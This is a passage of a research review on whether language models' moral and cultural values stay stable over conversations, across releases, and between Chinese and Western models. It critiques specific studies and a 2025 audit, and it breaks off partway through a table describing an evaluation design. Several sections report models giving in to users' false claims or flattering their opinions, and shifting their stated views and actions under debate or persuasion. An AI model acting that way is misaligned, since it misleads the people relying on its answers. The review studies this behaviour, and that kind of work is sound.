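When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can therefore make preferences look more orderly than they are. This also weakens Wu and colleagues' finding that most models keep the same order of values across steps, because that order comes from averages over thousands of stories. All five models in the transitivity study answered without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less consistent.

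### What a conversation does to a model's views

In a dilemma with five fixed steps, no one argues back as they might in a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions about their views before and after a task. For some questions, the models debated another model or were exposed to its attempts to persuade them over ten rounds. For others, they read long texts or did their own research online. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

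| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Asking the same question before and after keeps the content constant, which removes the main flaw in the five-step dilemmas. DeepSeek fell between the two OpenAI models in all but one column, so again the developer's country doesn't predict stability. The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how easily models change their answers in general, because the researchers chose questions on which one model complied and the other refused. These figures cover 60 safety questions, while the reading and research figures cover 51 political ones, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The percentages also include any answers that would have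 changed if the researchers had simply asked twice.

The models' stated views and actions changed by different amounts and at different times. Geng and colleagues also gave them tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a view. After a debate, 40.0% of Claude's actions changed, compared with 23.9% of DeepSeek's. Claude's stated views changed far less than its actions. Stated views changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on. Judged only by its stated views, Claude would have seemed steadier than DeepSeek, even though its actions changed more.

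How often a model changes its judgment also depends on which model it is debating. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated who was at fault in everyday conflicts. When a GPT model debated Gemini, the GPT model changed its verdict in 0.6% of cases and Gemini in 41.2%. When Gemini debated Claude, Gemini changed its verdict in 33.3% of cases and Claude in 34.1%. In the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stated views more than any other model after debate and persuasion, so how readily a model changes its position in one test may not predict how readily it does so in another.

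A model's views can also drift when nobody is arguing with it. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models tended to express a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly as the conversation continued, with especially large changes for Qwen. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models in the first turn to show unusually high or low benevolence, then asked them 100 questions in a row. In both cases, their answers gradually moved back towards neutral. The effect of a persona prompt that makes a model answer like a Chinese or American respondent might fade in the same way. If so, single-question tests would overstate how well the prompt works in a long conversation.

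*Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as random movement within limits instead of a steady decline, so it doesn't have to continue forever. The paper also separates losing track of earlier information from departing from intended values, which can look alike in a transcript. Drift seems to depend on the topic too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 for signs that they were moving away from their usual assistant character. They did this most in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and stayed generally stable in conversations about coding. This finding is about character, not values, but it may still be relevant to a woman asking about her ageing mother, because her conversation is much more like therapy than coding.

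### The missing cross-cultural test

None of these studies gives Chinese and Western models the same linked decisions in both Chinese and English and compares them with Chinese and American people. The closest is *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), which measured how the values in a debate change as it proceeds. GPT-5.4's drift score was 0.217 in Chinese and 0.211 in English, compared with 0.213 and 0.193 for human debaters. On this measure, the model drifted about as much as people did, and about equally in both languages. But the comparison includes no Chinese model, and the debates in the two languages covered different mixtures of topics. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and don't base their main claims on it.

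Other work covers parts of the problem. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared moral judgments in English and Chinese and found that models ranked moral priorities similarly in both (average rank correlation 0.88) but judged more leniently in Chinese. That suggests an evaluator could mistake a change in severity for a change in values. The test used single judgments, though, so it doesn't show whether a model's judgments in the two languages would diverge over a conversation. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates long conversations in several East and Southeast Asian languages, but it tests how well a model helps users from those cultures, not whether its values change.

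Testing persuasion in several languages makes it harder to tell why a model gives in. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) point out in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* that a model may accept a user's false claim either to please the user or because it doesn't know the facts in that language. They first check whether the model answers correctly without pressure, then whether it keeps that answer when the user pushes back. Models that gave in equally often could have quite different mixtures of the two failures, and models sometimes gave in even when they knew the answer. Value questions have no correct answers, but an evaluator could still record a model's unpressured view in each language before measuring how far an argument moves it.

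### From one release to the next

Even fewer studies have directly tested whether values stay stable from one version of a model to the next. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that newer and larger models are more decisive. Llama 2 7B often gave both options in a dilemma a substantial probability, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 usually put nearly all of it on one. A more decisive model can seem to have different values even when its preferences point the same way. Suppose an old model chooses family duty over a career with a probability of 0.6, and its successor does so with a probability of 0.95. Both favor family duty, but the old model will recommend the career in 40% of conversations and the new one in only 5%. Users would notice that difference, so an evaluator should report the direction and the strength of a preference separately.

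Researchers disagree about whether more capable models come closer to people's values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human choices about whom a driverless car should spare. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human choices on average (distance scaled with model size to the power of −0.10). The pattern held broadly for DeepSeek and Qwen as well as for Llama and Gemma. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite. On 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, each developer's larger and more capable models were further from a representative sample of Americans. The two studies used different dilemmas and different people, so both results can be true. Neither is a clean test of whether values stay stable across versions, because a larger model isn't the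 same as a later release. The differences between GPT versions on Hofstede's questionnaire are more direct evidence of that, but they rest on isolated survey questions.

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models in several languages. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini agreed with users' opinions much less often than earlier OpenAI models did. Much of the change came from neutral answers, so the newer models more often declined to take a side than defended one. Their answers still varied with the language, particularly on questions about atheism and abortion. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American people also differ on abortion, but the study names only American models.

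## Testing whether alignment with one culture carries over to another

A chatbot trained to match how people in China answer questions about ageing parents may have learned something about Chinese values in general, or only the answers to those questions. An evaluator can find out which by testing it on something the developer left out of the training data.

Which data to hold out of training depends on the claim being tested. Zhang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models lost so much variety, tested them on new people from the same 14 countries. That is a fairly easy test, because the models had already trained on answers from each country. To test a developer's claim that a chatbot has learned Chinese values in general, the evaluator should hold out questions, for example by training on questions about family and testing on questions about religion. To test a claim that the chatbot can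 work out what people in an unfamiliar country think, the evaluator should hold out entire countries.

A good score on a held-out country can still mislead, because people in different countries answer many questions alike. If most people everywhere say that family is very important, a chatbot that has learned this will match Egyptians' answers well even if it has learned nothing specific to Egypt. As a control, the evaluator can replace "Egypt" in the prompt with another country, such as Peru, and still compare the chatbot's answers with those of Egyptians. If the score hardly drops, the chatbot made little use of the country's name.

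### Predicting how a country answers

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used all three checks in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on World Values Survey results. Each prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer a question, and the model predicted the share of people there who chose each option.

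The models didn't write out their predictions. The researchers took the raw score zᵢ that a model gave to each option's letter as the first token of its answer, and converted these scores into probabilities:

P_model(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

They then trained the model to reduce KL(P_human‖P_model), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real answers and its predictions. This loss grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to an option that many people chose, so training strongly discourages a model from putting all its probability on one option.

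The training data covered 46 countries, including China and the United States, and 150 questions on subjects such as family, trust and migration. The researchers held out eight African countries, 11 countries with medium-sized economies (Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups), and a set of questions about politics. The table shows how closely Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the real answers, measured as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

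| Test set | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-sized economies, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-sized economies, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
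| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Training improved the fit on every test set. New questions were harder than new countries, probably because, for a new country, the model had already been trained on answers to the same questions from 46 other countries. Khan and colleagues found that a country's score on one cultural dimension poorly predicts its other scores, which is another reason to expect new questions to be hard.

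### When the prompt names the wrong country

After training, the average fit rose by 0.210 when the prompt named the right country and by 0.173 when it named a random one. About 82% of the gain therefore didn't depend on naming the right country. With a second measure of the distance between distributions, the share was 87%.

The model probably learned two things that apply to almost any country. One is to spread its predictions over several options. In the earlier example, where people split 40/30/20/10 over four options, a model that always picked option 2 scored 0.51. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.96 without using any information about the country or the question. The untuned base version of Llama-3-8B fits this explanation. It scored 0.765 before training, much higher than the Instruct version's 0.613, and training raised its score by only 0.047.

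The other is how people usually answer each question. When given the wrong country, the trained Instruct model scored about 0.83 on questions from its training data and about 0.76 on new ones. It seems to have memorized the typical answers to the questions it had seen.

The model also learned something about countries. Naming the right country improved the fit by 0.014 before training and by 0.037 afterwards. Cao and colleagues' results show that the fit of the trained models fell by an average of about 3% when the country was wrong. They report this average as 16.7%, which is closer to the sum of the seven models' drops.

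The control is also limited because different countries often give similar answers. Even a model that predicted every country's answers perfectly would score fairly well when given the wrong country. To judge how much national knowledge a model lacks, we would need to know how similar the real answers of two randomly chosen countries are.

A useful baseline is to predict the training countries' average answers for every new country. The paper reports that this scored only 0.509 to 0.518 on the training questions. That is hard to believe, because the trained model scored over 0.82 on the same questions when given a random country's name, and an average over many countries should usually be closer to a new country than one random country is. Someone should recalculate this baseline before treating it as evidence that the models learned more than an average.

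The order of the answer options mattered about as much as the country. When the researchers shuffled the options, the trained Instruct model's average fit fell from 0.823 to 0.782, slightly more than when they named the wrong country. They describe the effect as small, which is fair compared with the total gain from training.

### Models built on Qwen

Three of the seven models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. The two Vicuna models are older chatbots built on Llama 2.

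| Model | Before | After, wrong country | After, right country | Share of gain without the right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
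| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

The models' scores started far apart, but after training they were all within 0.01 of each other when the wrong country was named. Training seems to have taught the models nearly the same general pattern, whichever company built them. The share in the last column is highest for the models that started lowest, which had the most to gain from that pattern, so it is a poor way to rank how well models know different countries.

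Unlike the other models, the Qwen-based models usually fitted new questions slightly better than training questions in the held-out countries. But the researchers write that new questions were harder for every model. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which could also come from a mix-up in the order of the results.

Starting from a Chinese developer's model gave no clear advantage in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the training with the Chinese version of the survey, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.816 and the 7B Qwen-based model reached 0.791. The results don't include separate scores for China. Because China and the United States were both training countries, the study also can't show whether training on one country's answers helps a model predict the other's.

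The training also carried over to a different survey, from the Pew Research Center. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fit rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the countries with medium-sized economies. The researchers don't report the wrong-country control for this test, so most of the gain could again be a general improvement that isn't specific to each country.

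### Simulated respondents from the United States and China

In *Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to get more varied answers from models without training them. Their Diversity-Enhanced Framework has one model take each survey 20 times as a citizen of the United States or China. Each time, it randomly varies where the citizen lives, the model's text-generation settings, and how many of its earlier answers the model can see. The last change imitates a person who forgets parts of a long questionnaire.

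The researchers tested 11 models on 613 questions from American surveys and 540 from Chinese ones. With their framework, Mistral-7B-Instruct's average divergence from people's answers was 0.81, compared with 6.36 for an earlier method that produced no variety. Having the model list 20 answers at once gave an even lower divergence, 0.53, but the researchers prefer their framework because the lists mostly repeated the available options. This objection is sound, but it also applies partly to the framework, because random settings can make answers more varied, and so lower the divergence, even if the model has learned nothing about how Americans or Chinese people disagree.

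The paper mainly compares models based on Mistral with models based on Llama-3. The average divergence from American answers was 0.93 for the Mistral models and 1.28 for the Llama-3 models. For Chinese answers, the averages were 0.92 and 1.35. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the Mistral models understand the values of both countries better.

The statistical test makes this look more certain than it is. Its 52 degrees of freedom imply 27 scores per family, from three models scored on nine values each. Nine scores from one model are not independent, so the test effectively compares three models with three others. One of the four Llama-3 models in the study also seems to be missing from the test.

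The Llama-3 average includes Meta's base model, which has had no training in following instructions and fitted people worst of all 11 models, at 1.76. The other three Llama-3 models average 1.08 across both countries, compared with 0.92 for the three Mistral models, none of which is a base model. A model based on Llama-3 had the best fit of all, at 0.77.

The models' answers also matched young people's poorly. In both countries, they mostly resembled the answers of people aged 30 to 49 and rarely those of people under 30. The prompts said where each simulated citizen lived but not how old they were, so this result describes the models' default answers. The study doesn't show how well the models would match young people if the prompts specified a young age.

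### What extra Chinese training did for Llama-3

Llama-3-Chinese-8B, a Meta model that other developers trained further in Chinese, comes closest to a test of transfer between the two countries. Its average divergence was 1.13, against 1.34 for Meta's Instruct version. It fitted Chinese answers better than American ones, while Meta's version did the opposite. Its strengths on the Chinese questions included emancipative values (such as freedom and self-expression) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Liu and colleagues, who reuse these results in their later audit, conclude that the extra training improved the model's fit to Chinese people but did little to improve its fit to Americans.

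That is plausible, but results from one model aren't enough to establish it. Meta and the other developers used different training examples, so the switch to Chinese wasn't the only change. The American and Chinese surveys also asked different questions, which makes it hard to compare how closely a model matches each country's answers. A better test would measure the same model before and after the Chinese-language training and compare it with American and Chinese answers to the same questions.

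### Fine-tuning compared with human feedback

The audit also claims that "full-parameter fine-tuning" on diverse data preserves cultural variation better than reinforcement learning from human feedback does. These methods are not alternatives, because a developer can use both on the same model. Full-parameter fine-tuning means that training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, while reinforcement learning from human feedback refers to where the training signal comes from.

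The evidence comes mainly from two models built on Llama-3-8B. Dolphin, fine-tuned on varied, automatically generated examples, had an average divergence of 0.77. Meta's Instruct version, which was also trained on human feedback, did worse, at 1.34. But among the Mistral models, the Dolphin version did worse than Mistral's own Instruct model (0.97 versus 0.81). With so few models, the results could easily reflect which training examples each developer chose.

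These scores also measure how well a model fits each country, not how well it preserves the difference between them. The original paper contradicts the audit on that difference, reporting that the Llama-3 version of Dolphin, like most of the models, failed to preserve the variation between the United States and China. Mistral-7B-Instruct preserved it better.

A stronger comparison follows one model through successive stages of training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a series of models built from it, with a version released after each stage. Ziaei had the models answer as individual World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, each described in about 60 words covering age, sex, religion and general outlook. Ziaei then divided the spread (standard deviation) of the models' answers by the spread of the real respondents' answers, so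 1 means that a model's answers varied as much as people's did.

| Stage | Spread in Western countries | Spread in other countries | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |
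| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the survey | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% |

Most of the variety disappeared when the developers fine-tuned the model on example replies. The preference stage, which comes closest to human feedback, restored a little of it. This counts against the idea that human feedback is the main cause of lost variety. However, Ziaei measured variety among people within a country, while the audit's claim is about differences between countries. Some of the base model's variety was also error, since its answers varied more than people's did and were further from the real answers than the later versions' were.

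Fine-tuning on the survey improved accuracy on six questions that Ziaei had held out, but it further reduced the variety of the model's answers. The spread of answers fell to 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.60 for China and 0.73 for the United States. When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents who got the question, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10. The model was right 57.9% of the time, but always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, so much of its accuracy may again come from knowing the usual answer. All 12 countries were in the training data, so the study did not test transfer to new countries.

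The gap between Western and other countries was small in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B at every stage tested. But that model predicted only 38.4% of answers correctly before the survey training, so the small gap isn't evidence that it understands non-Western countries better.

### Training for several cultures together

If learning about one culture helps a model with others, a single model trained on many cultures should do better than separate models trained on one each. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CultureSPA, a method that uses no new survey answers. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate roughly 13,000 questions resembling those in the World Values Survey. The model answered each question once with no culture named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. Whenever naming a country changed the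 answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training example, for a total of 62,127.

Xu and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on how closely their answers matched each country's most common answers. Models that were only given the country's name in the prompt averaged 66.22. Separate models for each country averaged 66.75, and a single jointly trained model averaged 67.29. Xu and colleagues suggest that joint training helps a model learn how cultures relate to one another.

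The half-point advantage could also come from having more data. The joint model trained on all 62,127 examples, while the separate models averaged about 3,450 each. When the researchers used only a fifth of the examples, the separate models scored higher (66.19 versus 65.52). These scores are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed, so it is hard to tell whether half a point is more than noise.

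Joint training didn't help every country. The score for the United States rose from 70.31 to 72.54, while China's slipped from 65.51 to 65.10. When the starting model was Mistral, joint training raised both countries' scores, China's from 61.5 to 64.6, so the result depends on the starting model. These results don't show transfer, because every country in the test was also in the joint training data. To show it, the researchers would have to leave out one country at a time, train on the other 17 and test on the one left out.

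The method is also limited by its examples, which come from the model's own ideas about each culture. Training on them can make the model use those ideas more consistently but can't correct them. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on answers that stayed the same when a country was named, its answers moved further from those of people in Asia and Africa.

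*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on World Values Survey data alone separated cultures poorly, weakened performance on related tasks and reduced the factual knowledge models retained. Adding descriptions of what people consider acceptable in particular situations separated the cultures more clearly. The paper also describes earlier work in which training on data from other continents generally improved a model's fit to people in Oceania. That work had no wrong-country control, so the improvement could reflect either transfer between cultures or the general learning that Cao and colleagues found.

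### When a gain for one group costs another

Training can also make a model match one population better and another worse. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this by fine-tuning Bielik, the Polish model, on answers from the five groups it had matched worst. The test question, which was not used in training, asked how important God is in people's lives, from 1 to 10. Training reduced the model's misfit by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. But the worst-matched groups, which had been older Americans, were now all older Chinese people.

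The training may have mainly pushed Bielik's answers upwards. That would have brought them closer to those of Americans, who averaged 6.7 on this question, and further from those of Chinese respondents, who averaged 2.8. Before training, Bielik tended to stay near the middle. In the role of an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of such men chose 10. The study had only one test question, so it can't show how common this problem is, but it shows why evaluators have to check the groups that the training didn't target.

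Even on held-out questions and countries, a model may score well partly because it has learned one survey's wording and answer scales. *ACE-Align* (2026) reduces this risk by training on the World Values Survey and, for countries outside Africa, testing on the International Social Survey Programme, a separate project with its own questions. Adding the wrong-country control to that design would show whether a model had learned about a country or only how people generally fill in surveys.

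## Checking the 2025 audit of Chinese and Western models part by part

The broadest claims about Chinese and Western models come from *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, an audit that Liu and colleagues published in November 2025. They combined four methods and concluded that models from both regions have fundamentally unstable values and that neither region's approach generalises across cultures. All the audit's result tables and charts come from earlier papers, several by the same researchers, so its conclusions depend on what those papers found.

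### The case for the audit

Liu and colleagues reasonably object that most tests ask each question once. A model that does well may still answer differently later, miss the variety of human answers, or give no reasons that anyone can check. The researchers propose four tools to address these problems. A set of ethical dilemmas tests stability, and the Diversity-Enhanced Framework compares simulated citizens with real Americans and Chinese people. First-token fine-tuning trains models on real survey results. The fourth tool, MARK, comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and splits the simulation of a survey respondent into stages that people can inspect.

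The audit's main practical recommendation is that models shouldn't make a series of ethical decisions on their own where the stakes are high, as in healthcare or criminal justice. Models' choices depend on a dilemma's wording, shift as a situation develops, and favor some values over others even where people reasonably disagree. Chinese and Western models share these problems, so switching to a model from another country wouldn't solve them, and a person has to supervise.

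Liu and colleagues also list important limits. The moral theories behind the tests are mostly Western and may miss ideas such as Confucian *ren* (roughly, humaneness). The research covers only two countries and two languages, and developers rarely disclose their training data. Liu and colleagues don't mention that no model went through all four methods. GPT-4o, for example, went through only two, the ethical dilemmas and the MARK tests.

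| Claim in the audit | Source | Models tested | Did it compare Chinese and Western models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions' models prefer truth, the long term and the community | Yuan and colleagues | 20, with 11 in the analysis of preferences | Only two of the 11 were Chinese |
| Preferences shift from step to step | Wu and colleagues | 9, four of them Chinese | Yes, as individual models |
| Mistral models fit people's values better than Llama-3 models | Liu and colleagues (simulated citizens) | Two model families | No, both are Western |
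| Models under-represent young people | Same study | 11, two of them from Chinese companies | No, it compared groups of people |
| Larger models don't always fit better | Same study | Mainly two Mistral models | No |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning beats human feedback | Same study | Mainly two versions of Llama-3-8B | No |
| Training on survey results improves the fit | Cao and colleagues | 7, three of them built on Qwen | No |
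| MARK predicts answers more accurately | Liu and colleagues (MARK) | GLM-4-Air, Doubao and GPT-4o | Not on equal terms |

### Two sets of dilemmas under one name

In its most serious mix-up, the audit describes the 1,730 dilemmas of Yuan and colleagues as conflicts that intensify "across three sequential tasks". Each dilemma is a separate story with a single decision. The three tasks are different ways of asking about it: as a plain choice, with consequences added, or with a stated preference for one value.

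Later, the audit describes the same collection as having five steps and gives results for DeepSeek and GLM-4, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test. These results match those of a separate five-step study by Wu and colleagues, including which models count as stable or volatile. The audit cites that study in its review of earlier work but not beside these results. The 1,730 dilemmas aren't divided into steps, so they can't be used to reproduce the results.

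The audit's results are real, but they don't support its explanation. Liu and colleagues call the instability a "fundamental architectural limitation" and argue that architecture matters more than a developer's country. But they didn't vary the architecture while holding the training constant, and two of the nine models counted as stable, at least in rank. The study supports only the conclusion that stability didn't vary consistently with the developer's country.

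The claim that models from both regions rank values in the same order rests on little evidence from Chinese models. Yuan and colleagues tested seven Chinese models, but only Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B were consistent enough to stay in this analysis.

Liu and colleagues accurately call the individual against the community the most rigid pair of values. Yuan and colleagues did find that choices between truth and loyalty varied least, but this was when they added good or bad consequences. Rigidity instead measures how often a model keeps its choice after the prompt tells it to put the other value first. Models followed such instructions almost perfectly on truth and loyalty, but only about 60% of the time on the individual and the community.

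Both papers interpret this as strong attachment to the community. But without instructions, models chose the community less consistently than they chose truth. Which action serves "the individual" may also be less clear, in which case some of the apparent rigidity is confusion.

The audit also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached "83.1% accuracy" when the prompt stated which value to prefer. This figure is how often Claude switched from its original choice when told to favor the opposite value, so it measures obedience, not moral accuracy. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored slightly higher. The audit's recommendation that organisations explicitly state the values they want a model to follow is still sound, because Claude switched at most 44.1% of the time when the prompt only implied the preference through examples.

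### Tentative findings that became firm

The audit's strongest statistical result compares two Western models, Mistral and Llama-3, so it isn't evidence of how Chinese and Western models differ. In the text, Liu and colleagues attribute the result to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores, but their table reports t-tests. The p-values of 0.0041 and 0.0079 fit the t-tests, so the wrong name doesn't affect the numbers. A bigger problem is that they recommend the result as a guide to choosing models, even though it rests on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024.

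In the original study of simulated citizens, Liu and colleagues described their observations about model size and training as tendencies "that need to be confirmed by future research" and called for controlled experiments. The audit presents the same observations as findings without adding any experiments. Its main evidence on size is that Mixtral-8x7B gave more consistent answers than the smaller Mistral-7B but matched people's answers slightly less well (an average divergence of 0.99 against 0.81). One pair of models can show that a larger model isn't always better, but it can't establish the "non-linear" relationship that the audit describes. The consistency scores are also rough, because GPT-3.5 judged them from a 1% sample of each model's responses.

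The claim about full-parameter fine-tuning has the same weakness, and the original study contradicts it on preserving the differences between the two countries.

In Liu and colleagues' table, first-token training helped the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 far more than the base model, and the instruction-tuned version also finished slightly ahead. This conflicts with their related advice that developers match a model to survey data before teaching it to follow instructions, which they base on the claim that specialised training helps base models more.

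The findings about age and sex also need care. Liu and colleagues conclude that models align best with men in the United States and with women in China. But the chart behind this conclusion covers only mismatches, cases where a model didn't give the most popular answer. It shows who shared the models' less popular answers, not whom the models match best overall. People aged 30 to 49 dominated both the matches and the mismatches. Surveys of adults usually include more people in that 20-year range than under 30, so the make-up of the samples may partly explain why the models' answers appear to underrepresent the young.

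The evidence is weakest for the audit's claim that Chinese developers are adding multilingual data while Western ones experiment with architecture. Its main Chinese example, Llama-3-Chinese-8B, started as a Meta model. Its main Western example is Mixtral's "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses that design too. The audit also treats a lean towards American values as a Western trait, but the original study found it in most of the 11 models and didn't list Baichuan2, from a Chinese company, among the exceptions.

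The last part to check is the headline conclusion that neither approach generalises across cultures. The study of simulated citizens covered only two countries. Cao and colleagues covered many more but didn't compare developers from different countries. It is fair to say that nobody has shown that either region's models match people well across many cultures, but the audit didn't run a test that could rule this out.

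### Simulated public opinion as policy advice

Liu and colleagues suggest that governments use simulated citizens to find out how people might react to a policy before passing it, such as a new energy measure. They present this as an addition to public consultation, not a replacement for it. As evidence that the simulations are accurate, they report that first-token training improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fit by 34.3%.

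But most of that improvement didn't depend on knowing the country, as the test with wrong country names showed. The training helped least with capturing how a country's citizens differ from other people, which is what a government wants to know.

Cao and colleagues, who developed the method, caution in their paper against using language models to simulate survey results today, even after specialised training. Haijiang Liu and Daniel Hershcovich worked on both that paper and the audit.

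### MARK and its personality types

MARK (Multi-stAge Reasoning frameworK) is based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. In the version of the theory that MARK uses, each type relies on four mental functions in a fixed order, from the one that comes most naturally to one that emerges under extreme stress.

Suppose MARK is simulating a divorced, low-income factory worker aged 50. The language model first rates how stressful each of these facts is, from 0 to 100, and writes a profile with the most stressful ones. It then guesses the worker's two leading mental functions, which determine the personality type. It reasons about the survey question once for each of the four functions, allowing for stress, and gives each result a weight. Finally, it reviews the four results and picks an answer.

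Liu and colleagues tested MARK on World Values Survey respondents and counted how often it picked the option the respondent had chosen. The table compares it with the best of three simpler prompts, which gave the model the respondent's personal details and, in some cases, their political leanings or earlier opinions. The Chinese results are for prompts in Chinese.

| Respondents and model | Best simpler prompt | MARK | Difference in points |
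|---|---|---|---|
| American, GLM-4-Air | 26.98% | 33.69% | +6.7 |
| American, GPT-4o | 36.96% | 38.11% | +1.2 |
| American, Doubao-1.5-pro | 31.45% | 46.98% | +15.5 |
| Chinese, GLM-4-Air | 35.21% | 31.58% | −3.6 |
| Chinese, Doubao-1.5-pro | 30.55% | 45.16% | +14.6 |

These figures can't show whether Chinese models simulate people better than Western ones. The two Chinese models, GLM-4-Air and Doubao, each simulated 400 Americans. The researchers had sorted the respondents into 20 groups and, to save money, had GPT-4o simulate only the people at the groups' centres. The Chinese test also had just 20 respondents and no Western model.

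With GPT-4o, MARK's extra reasoning gained about one point over a prompt that gave only the person's continent, residential area and education. That simple prompt did better than MARK with all three models on the earth mover's distance for Americans. This score measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, so distant misses count more than near ones. MARK did better on the Jensen-Shannon score, which ignores the order of the options. The researchers didn't compare MARK with always giving each question's most common answer, which was right 52.6% of the time in Ziaei's test on other questions.

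MARK's accuracy stayed about the same when Liu and colleagues gave the simulated people random personality types, and when they used the types that another model judged to fit the people's real answers best. The researchers took this as a sign that MARK is robust, but it also suggests that the types contribute little. Combining several rounds of reasoning does matter, since GLM-4-Air's accuracy fell to about 16% when it used only one of the four functions. A useful test would be to run four rounds without any personality theory, which might work just as well.

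Myers-Briggs also has a poor reputation in psychological research. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable and less valid than the Big Five, which scores people on five broad traits. This means Myers-Briggs is more likely to give the same person different results on different occasions, and is a poorer measure of what it is supposed to measure. They chose it because its ordered functions give a model a procedure to follow, but that practical reason doesn't show that survey respondents think this way.

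This undermines the audit's claim that MARK makes decisions accountable. Liu and colleagues propose it as a way to meet legal demands for explanation, such as those in the EU's AI Act. But if a random personality type leads to much the same answers, the type is a poor explanation for them. MARK also explains the choices of an imaginary survey respondent, so a patient couldn't use it to learn why a model had recommended a particular treatment.

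### Why the case for human oversight survives

Liu and colleagues support their call for supervision by contrasting models with people, who they suggest reason from stable principles. None of the studies behind the audit gave people the same dilemmas for comparison. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom they cite for this contrast, is best known for arguing that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

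The recommendation is still sound without that contrast. Yuan and colleagues point out that no single set of moral values suits everyone, so a model's choices should follow the preferences of the people involved. Even if a hospital's chatbot were perfectly consistent and always put truth before loyalty, someone would still have to decide whether that was right for a particular patient and family.

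None of these studies had a person review a model's decisions, so they can't show what kind of supervision would work, or how often a reviewer would catch a bad decision or just approve it.

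## Designing an evaluation that follows models over time and across cultures

The 2025 audit used four methods but didn't test any model with all four. To test whether Chinese and Western models hold stable values, an evaluator would have to test the same models under every condition and give people from both countries the same decisions to make.

### What to vary

Suppose the evaluator writes 100 stories like that of the woman choosing between a job abroad and her ageing mother. Each story has five linked decisions, and each decision sets family duty against personal freedom. A model's score is the share of decisions in which it favors family duty, from 0 to 1. The evaluator varies seven factors:

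| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Origin | Chinese or Western developer |
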